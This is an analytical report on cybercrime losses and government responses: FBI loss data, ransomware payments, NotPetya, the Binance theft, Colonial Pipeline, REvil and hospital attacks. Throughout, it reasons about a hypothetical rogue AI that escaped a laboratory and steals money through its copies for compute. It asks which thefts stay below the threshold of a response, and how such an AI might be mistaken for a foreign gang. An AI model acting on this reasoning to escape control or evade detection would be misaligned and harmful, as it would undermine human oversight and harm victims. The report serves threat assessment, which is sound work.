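The most detailed figures for the United States come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which totals the complaints victims send to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received just over a million complaints, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Reported losses were 26% higher than in 2024 and about five times the 2020 total, and came to roughly $60 for every person in the country.

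| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

In business email fraud, a criminal typically poses as a supplier or an executive and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. Most of the investment fraud involved cryptocurrency, and the scammer often befriended the victim over weeks before suggesting an investment.

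These totals are certainly too low, because they depend on victims coming forward, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* points out that an unknown number never do. The ransomware figure is the least useful, because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of hiring specialists to repair the damage. It also omits attacks reported directly to an FBI field office, and some companies report an attack without giving any loss.

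Estimates of ransom payments are more than twenty times higher. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, counted about $1.1 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and $734 million in 2024, according to its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). It used the suspicious-transaction reports that banks and other financial companies must file. Its totals include some payments that victims attempted but did not complete, and they miss any that no financial company noticed. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, instead uses the public record of transactions. It found about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected to revise this to about $900 million as it linked more accounts to criminals, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The two methods give similar results for 2024,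 when Chainalysis's revised total was $892 million, so somewhat under a billion dollars a year seems a reasonable estimate.

But ransom payments are only part of the damage. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total Chainalysis found that ransomware victims paid that year.

### Why the trillions do not hold up

The press and policy papers also cite much larger numbers. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the firm's prediction that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025. The firm reached that number by applying compound growth to an estimate of $3 trillion for 2015, so it does not measure what happened in 2025. The total also combines stolen money with reputational harm and lost productivity, which are much harder to measure. The blogger garwarner (2021)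 called the firm's earlier figure of $6 trillion "preposterous".

One high estimate does have a stated method. An analysis from NIST, the US standards agency, put the losses of American businesses at between $168 billion and $770 billion, or 0.9% to 4.1% of the country's economic output. The same percentages of the world economy, which is roughly $100 trillion, would be $0.9 trillion to $4.1 trillion, so a world total in the low trillions is not absurd. But the estimate relies on a 2005 survey, and 77% of the 36,000 businesses surveyed did not respond, so it cannot support a confident claim about the world today. The lower figure assumes that the businesses that didn't respond lost nothing.

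Academic researchers have generally arrived at lower figures. Anderson, Barton, Böhme and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, now happens online. In slides, co-author Clayton (2020) put the cost per person at tens of dollars for fraud that had moved online, about ten cents for cybercrime in the narrow sense, and around $100 for spending on defence.

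Reported losses of about $21 billion a year are a sound minimum for the United States, but how much higher the true figure is remains unknown. This weakens the earlier comparison between rogue AI thefts and a trillion dollars of damage. If 100,000 copies stole $880 million a year to pay for their computers, they would take about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI, and slightly more than all the ransom payments Chainalysis found for 2025. The thefts would be a noticeable part of the problem if anyone realised they were connected.

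### Why such losses rarely bring more than policing

The losses are spread across a very large number of separate crimes. An investment fraud that takes $118,500 may cost a family its savings, but it does not require a decision from a head of state. The FBI receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, and each is a case for a bank or a police officer. An attacker who took $20.9 billion from one place would probably get a government's full attention.

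Many victims also do not report the crime, some because they do not know they have been robbed. In 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 people they had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% had not realised it was a scam. Companies have other reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of losing customers or being sued. Officials therefore learn of the losses late and a few at a time, which makes public alarm less likely.

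When victims do report a crime, the authorities usually try to recover the money. An FBI team asks banks to freeze transfers before criminals can move the funds, and in 2025 it froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion at stake. But it took on only 3,900 incidents, compared with more than a million complaints.

Insurance can also reduce the pressure on governments, because an insured company can turn to its insurer to cover some of the loss. The insurer then recovers the cost through everyone's premiums. This probably explains little of why governments tolerate fraud against individuals, who seldom have such cover, and more of why they tolerate attacks on companies.

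A government that wants to do more has to work out whom to pursue. One ransomware attack may involve a broker who sells access to a company's network, a developer who rents out the malicious software, and a third criminal who uses both. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. FinCEN found 267 ransomware variants in three years of reports, and a new variant may belong to a new gang or to an old one that has changed its software.

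Even a correct attribution may not lead to an arrest. Many attackers operate from countries whose authorities do not act against them. According to the law firm Orrick (2022), FinCEN linked about 75% of the ransomware incidents that companies reported for the second half of 2021 to actors in Russia. In 2024 American prosecutors named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the leader of LockBit, but the United States could not simply send officers to arrest him. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

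Finally, most cybercrime leaves services running. A company that loses $123,000 to email fraud opens the next morning as usual, and its customers may never hear about it. The Colonial Pipeline attack, by contrast, interrupted the fuel supply. Officials now plan around this distinction. At a conference in August 2026, reported in Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine*, Joseph Alm of the US Department of Homeland Security said that cyber compromise was no longer a "black swan". Alm wanted organisations to assume that attackers would get in and to prepare to keep operating. Canadian officials were working out which basic services they would have to preserve if the country lost internet access for three months.

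Cynthia Kaiser and Matt Hartman, who held senior cyber posts in the US government and now work in the security industry, criticise this attitude in CyberScoop's *We’ve seen ransomware cost American lives*. They argue that attacks have become so routine that people overlook or forget even serious harm. They want the government to designate some ransomware groups as foreign terrorist organisations, which could allow stronger sanctions and intelligence operations. Their employers could gain from a tougher policy, but they saw from the inside how governments decide which attacks to prioritise.

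### Whether one very large loss is enough

Governments may respond weakly to dispersed financial losses because the losses are spread out, or because financial losses do little to prompt action even when they are concentrated. Two cases in which a single attack did billions of dollars of damage help distinguish these explanations.

NotPetya was malicious software that spread in June 2017 from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping group Maersk. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The usual estimate of the damage, about $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. In February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military. The US Treasury announced sanctions the following month, citing NotPetya along with other Russian operations, and in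 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

This went beyond routine policing, but it was slow, and it is doubtful whether it meets the definition of a decisive response. Sanctions restricted the money and travel of the people they named but left the responsible unit with its computers and network access. Ukrainian officials accused the same unit of trying to cut off electricity in 2022. The case also doesn't show whether financial losses alone would provoke a response, since NotPetya was an attack by one state on another that had spread to the rest of the world. The governments would have had reasons to condemn Russia even if the losses had been much smaller.

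The companies that NotPetya hit turned to their insurers as well as to governments. The American drug company Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion, and some of its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled in Merck's favour in the dispute over the policies' wording.

The Binance theft is a better test of whether financial loss alone provokes a decisive response, because nobody's fuel or hospital depended on the stolen money. On or about October 29, 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That equals roughly 30% of all the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. It is also about three times the $2 billion that Chainalysis estimated North Korea's hackers stole that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*).

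The FBI blamed North Korea about two days later. It published cryptocurrency addresses that it said the hackers controlled and urged exchanges and other companies to block transactions involving them, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The Secret Service and the US tax authority's criminal investigators joined the request, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026). By then the hackers were already converting the money into another currency, and the FBI expected them to move it through services that swap digital assets within moments.

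Several agencies therefore acted within days, which is much faster than the response to NotPetya and far more than an ordinary fraud victim can expect. They tried to cut off the stolen money, but their first public step was a request to private companies, which required little of the government. The FBI had issued a similar notice in February 2025, when it blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. That notice did not prevent the Binance theft, which was four times as large. The first days after the Binance theft are a poor guide to how far governments will eventually go, since sanctions over NotPetya took most of a year.

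Both cases had a foreign state behind them, which affects both what governments can do and what they want to do. Sanctions and public blame put pressure on a government or on named officials. A rogue AI that stole the same amount would have no officials to sanction. But attacking its computers would carry less risk of starting a conflict with a nuclear-armed country, unless the computers were in one.

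### Whether "tolerate" is the right word

The record of arrests suggests that governments live with much cybercrime because they cannot reach the criminals, not because they choose to leave them alone. Indian authorities have cooperated with the FBI against fraudulent call centres since 2022, and their joint operations have led to more than 475 arrests. American investigators have no comparable arrangement with Russia. Governments do pursue ordinary fraud where the local police will help, even though no single theft is a national event.

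Accumulated losses can also bring a targeted campaign, which counts as a decisive response. The FBI describes a new Scam Center Strike Force as a reaction to the "massive losses" from cryptocurrency investment scams, which reached $7.2 billion in 2025. Prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service are working together to pursue the leaders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia and disable the American internet services they use. The strike force is evidence that a quiet crime can't grow indefinitely without consequences, but money was probably not the only motive, because many of the compounds rely on the forced labour of trafficked people. The compounds are also large physical places with identifiable bosses, which gives investigators a target that scattered thefts do not.

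Police have run similar campaigns against ransomware groups. In January 2023 the US Justice Department announced that FBI agents had spent months inside the network of one group, Hive. They had quietly passed decryption keys to victims, saving them an estimated $130 million in ransom, before seizing the group's servers with German and Dutch help. Hive did not return under that name, but later in 2023 a new group, Hunters International, appeared with software that closely resembled Hive's. It said it had bought the code.

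LockBit kept its name and was soon back online after the seizure of February 2024, but the campaign set its business back by about two years. It was only the seventh most reported ransomware variant in the FBI's figures for 2025. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* ranks it fourth worldwide for the first quarter of 2026, with 163 victims listed on its site. Criminals sometimes exaggerate such lists, but the recovery seems real.

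The effect on ransomware as a whole is harder to judge. After the operations against LockBit and another large group, ALPHV, FinCEN recorded that payments fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, while incidents fell by only 2%. Chainalysis found that payments stayed roughly level in 2025, though gangs claimed 50% more attacks. The takedowns may have helped hold payments down, but victims had also become less willing to pay, and only 28% did so in 2025. Chainalysis thought the police operations had split the large gangs into many smaller ones. The FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants in 2025.

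Governments tolerate the total amount of cybercrime much more than they tolerate any particular group. A gang that becomes large and recognisable is likely to attract a campaign against it eventually, but its members or customers often carry on elsewhere. Ngo was therefore right that size attracts attention, at least when investigators can link many crimes to one organisation. But this history also supports Wijk's doubts about removal, because cybercrime has continued despite repeated and serious efforts against the people behind it.

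### The 2026 American programme

The United States has since made it easier to act against groups of any size. In March 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order against cybercrime and fraud. The order treated these crimes as often committed by international criminal organisations with support from foreign states, according to Orrick's *White House releases cybercrime executive order and strategy document* (2026). The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of August 12, creates a programme in which private companies may break into the computers of foreign criminal groups to collect information or to disrupt and destroy the groups' systems.

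The companies work under government control. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that discovers it has mistakenly hit an American computer must stop and report the incident.

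Several features of the programme suggest that the response threshold is falling. The definition of a target sets no minimum loss, so a group that has defrauded one American could in principle qualify. Officials may also assume that a group is independent of any foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, which removes part of the attribution problem. Companies can propose operations using information from other businesses, so the government no longer has to supply all the staff or spot every target. A bank losing money to a fraud gang could pass what it knows to one of these companies without waiting for the gang to cause a national crisis.

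However, permission to act is weaker evidence than action. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, reads the memorandum as a sign of a tougher American posture, but thinks much depends on how officials carry it out and how much risk companies will accept. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, note that key details were still missing. The directors had 60 days to write operating procedures and must send the White House a first status report in February 2027.

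Such operations could also hit the wrong target. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* discusses the difficulty of keeping them below the level of an armed attack, and argues that handing them to AI agents could make accidental escalation more likely. If an early operation went badly, officials might become more cautious again.

The programme would be hard to use against a rogue AI because it targets foreign groups, and an AI that had escaped from a Californian laboratory might be neither foreign nor, in law, a group. Copies running on hijacked household devices in the United States would be even harder to reach, since operations that affect Americans need a separate legal review and sometimes a court's permission. The programme would be easiest to use if officials mistook the AI for a foreign criminal gang. They could then approve an operation against its servers abroad without learning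 that no human was behind the thefts.

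## Why the Colonial Pipeline attack brought a national response

A fuel shortage explains much of the national response to the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. The criminals collected about $4.4 million, less than a thousandth of the more than $6 billion that hackers took from Binance in October 2026. Yet President Joe Biden addressed the country about the attack within a week, and the US military was disrupting ransomware gangs before the end of the year. The attack did not cause every measure that followed it, however, and the toughest ones hit a different gang.

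### How a locked business network stopped the fuel

Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security* (Blount, 2021) that an employee found a ransom note on the business network just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May. A supervisor ordered the pipeline halted, and by 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of it. The pipeline normally carried nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast.

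The attackers had locked Colonial's business computers. Colonial closed the pipeline itself because nobody yet knew how far the malicious software had spread, and the company wanted to keep it away from the computers that controlled the flow of fuel.

Blount decided that evening to negotiate, and the company paid 75 bitcoins the next day. He admitted at the hearing that the attackers' unlocking tool was "not perfect" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Colonial restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, but a month later it was still restoring some of its finance systems. While the pipeline was shut, drivers bought fuel in a panic, and many filling stations ran out.

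### The size of the ransom

The $4.4 million ransom was very small by the standards of cybercrime. In 2020, the losses that victims reported to the FBI added up to that much about every nine hours. The amount was also not unusual for DarkSide, the gang responsible, whose earlier ransoms had not led the president to get involved. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic calculated that DarkSide had received more than $90 million in ransoms since October 2020, according to Paladin Capital Group's *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate's Share of the DarkSide Ransom*.

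The German chemical distributor Brenntag, another DarkSide victim, paid the gang about $4.4 million in the same week, after an attack on its North American business. No public shortage followed, and few people outside the security industry heard about the attack.

Colonial's official status as critical infrastructure does not generally explain the difference in response. At the June hearing he chaired, Senator Gary Peters called the company one of hundreds of ransomware victims in critical infrastructure so far that year. Very few of the other attacks left voters queuing for fuel. The Lewistown Sentinel (2021) reported that Biden's staff knew Republicans were eager to compare him with Jimmy Carter, whose presidency had suffered from a national fuel shortage. The attack also made ransomware more visible in the United States than it had been before, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3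 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021).

The amount of damage does not seem to explain why the government responded so quickly. The shutdown probably cost fuel companies and their customers far more than the ransom, but NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, and the American government took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly. In the Colonial case, federal agencies began issuing emergency orders within two days.

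### What the attack caused, sped up or merely coincided with

| Date in 2021 | Government action | Part the attack played |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May | Emergency declaration relaxing driving-hour limits for fuel deliveries | Caused it |
| 11–12 May | Waivers of fuel standards and of limits on foreign ships | Caused them |
| 12 May | Executive order on cybersecurity | Coincided with it |
| 27 May and 20 July | Compulsory security rules for pipelines | Caused them |
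| 7 June | Recovery of 63.7 bitcoins of the ransom | Caused it, though the task force involved already existed |
| 16 June | Biden's warning to President Vladimir Putin about critical sectors | Sped it up and made it more specific |
| 9 July | Second warning to Putin | Contributed, but the Kaseya attack was the trigger |
| Autumn | Operations against the REvil gang | Sped them up, along with the JBS and Kaseya attacks |

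The fastest measures all dealt with fuel supply. The federal trucking regulator's *Regional Emergency Declaration* (FMCSA, 2021), issued on 9 May, covered 17 states and the District of Columbia and attributed the shutdown to "network issues". By 11 May nine departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, were meeting as a response group, according to a White House fact sheet from that day. Biden estimated that the extraordinary measures had sent stations enough fuel to fill over five million vehicles. Most of these steps would have made equal sense if a flood had closed the pipeline, and none of the waivers affected DarkSide.

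Work on the executive order began before the pipeline attack, although Biden signed it the day the pipeline restarted. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Executive Order* (2021), an official said the work began in the second week of the administration. KRCU's *Biden Order To Require New Cybersecurity Standards In Response To SolarWinds Attack* (2021) reported that officials were already putting the final touches on the order in April. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers had used the software company's updates to enter about a dozen government agencies and 100 large companies.

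SolarWinds also shows that a cyberattack can provoke a government response without disrupting the public. The intruders spent nine months inside the networks without interrupting fuel or electricity supplies, but the United States still imposed sanctions on Russia and rewrote its own security rules because a rival state had spied on the government. A rogue AI that got into government networks might provoke a similar reaction, particularly if officials mistook it for a foreign intelligence service.

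The pipeline rules, by contrast, were a result of the attack. On 13 May, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021), Biden said that the president could not dictate cybersecurity measures to private companies. Two weeks later the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, ordered critical pipeline companies to report cyber incidents and keep a cybersecurity coordinator on call at all hours. In TSA's *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators* (2021), the homeland security secretary cited the attack as a reason. A second order in July required specific protections. White House official Anne Neuberger said in Axios' *Biden cyber legacy defined by AI, China and software security* (2025) that every American pipeline met the baseline requirements by January 2025. The rules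 may be the most lasting result of the attack, although they were defensive.

Recovering part of the ransom hurt the criminals more directly. The Department of Justice announced that investigators had followed the payment through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key, which works like a password. They seized 85% of the coins, but bitcoin's price had fallen, so these were worth $2.3 million, just over half of what Colonial had paid. The coins came from the share of the affiliate, the partner who had carried out the break-in using DarkSide's software, and not from the gang's own cut. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described the seizure as the first of its kind by the ransomware task force, which the department had set up in April, before the attack.

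### The warning to Putin

Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June. Biden said the Russian government had not been involved in the Colonial attack, but that the criminals lived in Russia, which made the country a safe haven for them. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), Biden said he gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack, and asked him how he would feel if ransomware struck the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. Putin replied that it would matter. Biden denied making threats, but said that if Russia violated these basic norms, "we will respond with cyber".

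The list showed publicly what the United States most wanted to protect, but it did not make very clear which attacks would provoke a strong response. Its 16 sectors include food, finance, information technology and commercial buildings, and together they cover much of the economy. American officials plainly did not intend to use the military every time ransomware hit an office building.

### The campaign against REvil

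REvil, another Russian-speaking gang, had by then attacked the meat company JBS, shutting nine beef plants in the United States. JBS paid an $11 million ransom, two and a half times what Colonial had paid. In early July REvil attacked Kaseya, whose software other companies use to manage their customers' computers, and the attack spread to as many as 1,500 businesses.

Fortune (2021) reported that the White House said the damage from the Kaseya attack appeared minimal. Biden still called Putin a week after the attack began and demanded action. PBS's *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals* (2021) said the message largely repeated the one in Geneva, with no immediate measures behind it. But an attack with minimal damage probably would not have led to a presidential call a few months earlier. Because of Colonial, the next large ransomware attack drew more attention before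 anyone knew how much harm it had done.

*REvil Is Down* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021) recounts how an allied intelligence agency had secretly broken into REvil's servers. The gang went offline in July after one of its members disappeared, then returned in September. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, then used what the ally had obtained to block access to the site where REvil published its victims' names. The gang searched its servers, found traces of the earlier break-in and quit in October. In November, American prosecutors announced that they had charged two men and recovered about $6 million. The Treasury imposed sanctions, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about REvil's leaders.

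The deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, decided to treat ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure as a security threat akin to terrorism. Tom Kellermann, a security executive who advised the US Secret Service, said in Arab News' *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021) that this gave prosecutors a legal basis for seeking help from the military and intelligence agencies, which had previously stayed away. The head of Cyber Command later confirmed that the military had acted against ransomware groups to "impose costs" (*U.S. military has acted against ransomware groups, general acknowledges*, 2021).

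The Colonial attack probably hastened this change without being its only cause. An outside coalition had submitted an 80-page plan against ransomware the month before (The Record's *Biden*, 2021), so officials who suddenly wanted to act had proposals ready.

Alperovitch and Ward argue that fear of arrest, more than the disruption itself, finally drove REvil offline. "They were looking for me," one of its leaders wrote before leaving. The same pressure might not work on a rogue AI, which could not be arrested and would have no associates hoping to collect a reward. Officials would have to rely instead on removing its copies and cutting off its money.

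### What the criminals learned

DarkSide tried to calm things down three days after the shutdown. "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society," it wrote in a statement that Krebs on Security (2021) reproduced. It promised to check the companies its partners wanted to attack, to avoid "social consequences".

Within days, DarkSide announced that it had lost its servers and its money and was shutting down. It hinted that law enforcement was responsible, but the Justice Department would not confirm any American role. The Record's *Darkside ransomware gang says it lost control of its servers & money* (2021) raised the possibility that the gang was using Biden's threats as cover to keep its partners' share of the money.

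Other criminals reacted too. Three large cybercrime forums banned ransomware advertisements, according to The Hacker News (2021). Cyclonis' *DarkSide Group Hit by Server Shutdowns* reported that REvil told its partners not to attack government, health or educational bodies, and that another gang, Avaddon, required its partners to clear their targets with its leaders.

Some gangs may have learned to avoid attacks that would provoke an American government response. In a joint advisory published by American, British and Australian agencies in February 2022, the FBI reported that some gangs had turned from very large American organisations to mid-sized ones to reduce scrutiny. But the British and Australian agencies had seen gangs attack organisations of all sizes throughout 2021, so any such caution applied mainly to the United States.

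REvil's conduct suggests the opposite. It attacked JBS about two weeks after announcing limits on its targets. Food was not on its list of forbidden targets, so the gang may have kept to its rules and still misjudged what would alarm Americans. The Kaseya attack then reached schools and hospitals, according to The Nation Thailand's *Biden tells Putin the U.S. will take any necessary action* (2021). REvil had promised to spare both, but the attack spread through Kaseya's customers, so the gang may not have known in advance whom it would hit.

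DarkSide chose to attack Colonial, but it could not control how the company and the public would react, and much of the harm came from Colonial's precautionary shutdown of the pipeline and from drivers' panic buying. A rogue AI could not control such reactions either, even if it understood that fuel queues were dangerous to it. Most attacks on critical infrastructure in 2021 did not lead to a national crisis, but the gangs carried out so many that a few did.

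The security company Intel 471 doubted from the start that the gangs had changed their ways and predicted that many would return under new names, according to Krebs on Security's *DarkSide Ransomware Gang Quits After Servers, Bitcoin Stash Seized* (2021). A gang called BlackMatter appeared in July, and American agencies soon described it as a possible rebrand of DarkSide. The operators of DarkSide and BlackMatter had evidently not lost everything in May, because they moved about $6.8 million in bitcoin when REvil fell in October, according to *DarkSide ransomware gang moves some of its Bitcoin after REvil got hit* (Dissent, 2021).

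BlackMatter published its own list of forbidden targets, which included pipelines, power plants and hospitals. In September it attacked an Iowa grain cooperative, which protested that it was critical to the food supply. The gang answered that the cooperative did not meet its definition. BlackMatter closed in November, and the FBI later linked many of the developers and money launderers of a large gang called ALPHV to DarkSide and BlackMatter. ALPHV had limited its targets as a matter of business policy. When police disrupted the gang in 2023, the limits no longer protected it, and it told its partners that they could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants.

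### Whether the response was decisive

The emergency measures of May 2021 were exceptional, but they were not a decisive response as defined here. They were meant to move fuel, and that month the government did little in public against the attackers beyond promising to disrupt them. It later recovered the ransom from one of them, but that operation was more like good police work than a campaign.

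The campaign against REvil does qualify. Several agencies set out to break up one group, and they accepted losses and risks to do it. For weeks, the FBI held back a key that could have unlocked the files of Kaseya's customers while it pursued the gang. Cyber Command's operation led REvil to discover the allied break-in, which ended a valuable source of intelligence. The United States also took some risk of a confrontation with Russia. Ngo would expect a government to do this to a large criminal organisation. But REvil was already large before 2021, and the full effort came only after the attacks on Colonial, JBS and Kaseya.

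Success against REvil itself was fairly lasting. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 people it accused of belonging to the gang, though it largely stopped cooperating when it invaded Ukraine the next month. In 2024 an American court sentenced one of the Kaseya attackers to nearly 14 years in prison.

Ransomware overall declined in 2022 and rose again in 2023. Chainalysis estimated in early 2024 that ransom payments fell from $983 million in 2021 to $567 million in 2022, then rose to $1.1 billion in 2023. Critical infrastructure organisations reported 649 ransomware attacks to the FBI between June and December 2021, about 93 a month. The monthly average fell to 73 in 2022 and rose to 99 in 2023.

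The American campaign may have contributed to the dip, but the war in Ukraine also disrupted gangs with members in both Russia and Ukraine, and victims were becoming less willing to pay. Even if the campaign caused the whole dip, its effect on the total lasted little more than a year. By then LockBit and ALPHV had grown large enough to prompt separate campaigns against them.

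## Why some attacks on hospitals and public services moved governments and most did not

An attack on a hospital usually does not bring a stronger government response than an attack on a fuel company, even though it endangers lives more directly. American health organisations reported 460 ransomware attacks to the FBI in 2025, more than any other critical infrastructure sector, as John Riggi of the American Hospital Association points out in Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Most such attacks lead only to an investigation and weeks of repair work, so an attack on a hospital is not enough by itself to provoke a decisive response.

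The 25-bed Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire is more typical than any of the famous cases. It began turning ambulances away on 9 November 2026 because of a cyber incident and was still doing so on 4 December, according to Hicks (2026), in *THE HOSPITAL IS OPEN. THE COMPUTERS AREN’T*. Outpatients could not get laboratory tests or scans there, and a hospital in nearby Keene had to take some of its patients. Hicks found no evidence that anyone had died. Earlier that November, a health industry group told its members to lock down their systems after attacks on cold storage systems, including a French blood bank's, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack*.

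Hospital attacks probably kill people. Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay compared the dates of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In their study, which Hicks describes, patient numbers fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack. Patients already in the hospital when the attack began were 34% to 38% more likely to die there. If three in every hundred of them would normally have died, about four did. In an earlier version of the study, the team estimated that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

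But researchers can detect these deaths only by comparing thousands of patients, and nobody can say which patients would otherwise have lived. Even a single, well-known death can be hard to blame on an attack. In 2020, ransomware hit Düsseldorf's university hospital, and a woman died after her ambulance had to take her to another city instead. German prosecutors considered a homicide case against the hackers but dropped the idea because they could not show that the delay had made a difference.

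### The best-known attacks

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but still had problems, many because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, much as Colonial shut down its pipeline. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere.

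NHS England declared a major incident that afternoon, and in the evening a security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices. The British government took until December 2017 to join the United States in publicly blaming North Korea for the attack. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer the following September.

Ireland suffered a more complete shutdown. On 14 May 2021, a week after the Colonial attack, the Russian-speaking gang Conti locked computers belonging to the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health system. The HSE switched off all its systems nationwide. Hospitals went back to paper, cancelled many outpatient appointments and struggled to provide scans and some cancer treatment. The government refused to pay, and soldiers helped with the recovery. Six days after the attack, Conti handed over an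 unlocking tool for free but still threatened to publish patients' data. Full recovery took about four months. Irish police later seized web domains the gang had used, but Ireland had no realistic way to arrest the gang's leaders in Russia.

In April 2022 Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other government bodies. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, which held up trade, and some public employees were not paid in full. President Carlos Alvarado refused to pay a ransom. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on 8 May, declared a national emergency the same day and later said the country was at war. Conti raised its demand from $10 million to $20 million and threatened to overthrow the government. At the end of May another gang, Hive, attacked the agency that runs the public hospitals, forcing it to reschedule more than 30,000 appointments.

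Chaves's national emergency is hard to classify. Declaring one is among the strongest measures a government can take, but this one let officials hire people and buy equipment faster and did not weaken Conti. It was more like the American fuel waivers of 2021 than the campaign against REvil. The United States had offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders two days before Chaves took office.

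The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 did far more financial damage. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims between American health providers and insurers. ALPHV, the gang that had told its partners two months earlier that they could now attack hospitals, locked the company's systems and stole its data. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. Pharmacies could not process many prescriptions, some patients waited for surgery, and hospitals lost an estimated $100 million a day. At the end of March, providers were still waiting for about $6.3 billion. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, five times what Colonial had paid, and eventually notified about 190 million people that the attack had exposed their data.

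Federal agencies issued a warning about ALPHV, offered financial relief to health providers and put up a $10 million reward. They also began investigating whether Change Healthcare had broken privacy rules. ALPHV disappeared in early March, apparently because its leaders had kept the ransom and cheated the partner who carried out the attack, rather than because of government action.

In June 2024 the Qilin gang attacked Synnovis, a company that does blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. Hospitals could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so the NHS appealed for donors with type O blood, which doctors can give to most people. A year later the NHS confirmed that the attack had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. The British police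 investigated. Ministers later cited the attack when they introduced a bill to tighten security rules for suppliers, but they did not announce a campaign against Qilin.

A smaller attack can also bring in soldiers. When hackers broke into the network of St Paul, Minnesota, in July 2025, the city shut down most of its systems. Residents could not pay bills online, and public buildings lost their internet connection, but emergency calls still worked. The mayor declared a local emergency, and the governor sent in the National Guard's cyber specialists. They were there to help the city recover, so their deployment is weak evidence of how seriously anyone took the attackers.

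### Comparing the cases

The table separates what governments did for the public from what they did about the attackers.

| Attack | What stopped | Deaths officials linked to it | Help for the public | Action against the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Some services at a third of England's NHS trusts, for up to a week | None | Major incident within hours | Public blame after seven months, charges after sixteen |
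| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Nearly half the East Coast's fuel supply, for over five days | None | Emergency declaration and fuel waivers within days | Partial recovery of the ransom; a later military operation against another gang |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Computers across the national health system, for weeks or months | None | Military help with recovery | Seizure of web domains; British and American sanctions on gang members in 2023 |
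| Costa Rica, 2022 | Tax, customs and pay systems, then hospital records | None | National emergency | American reward offer |
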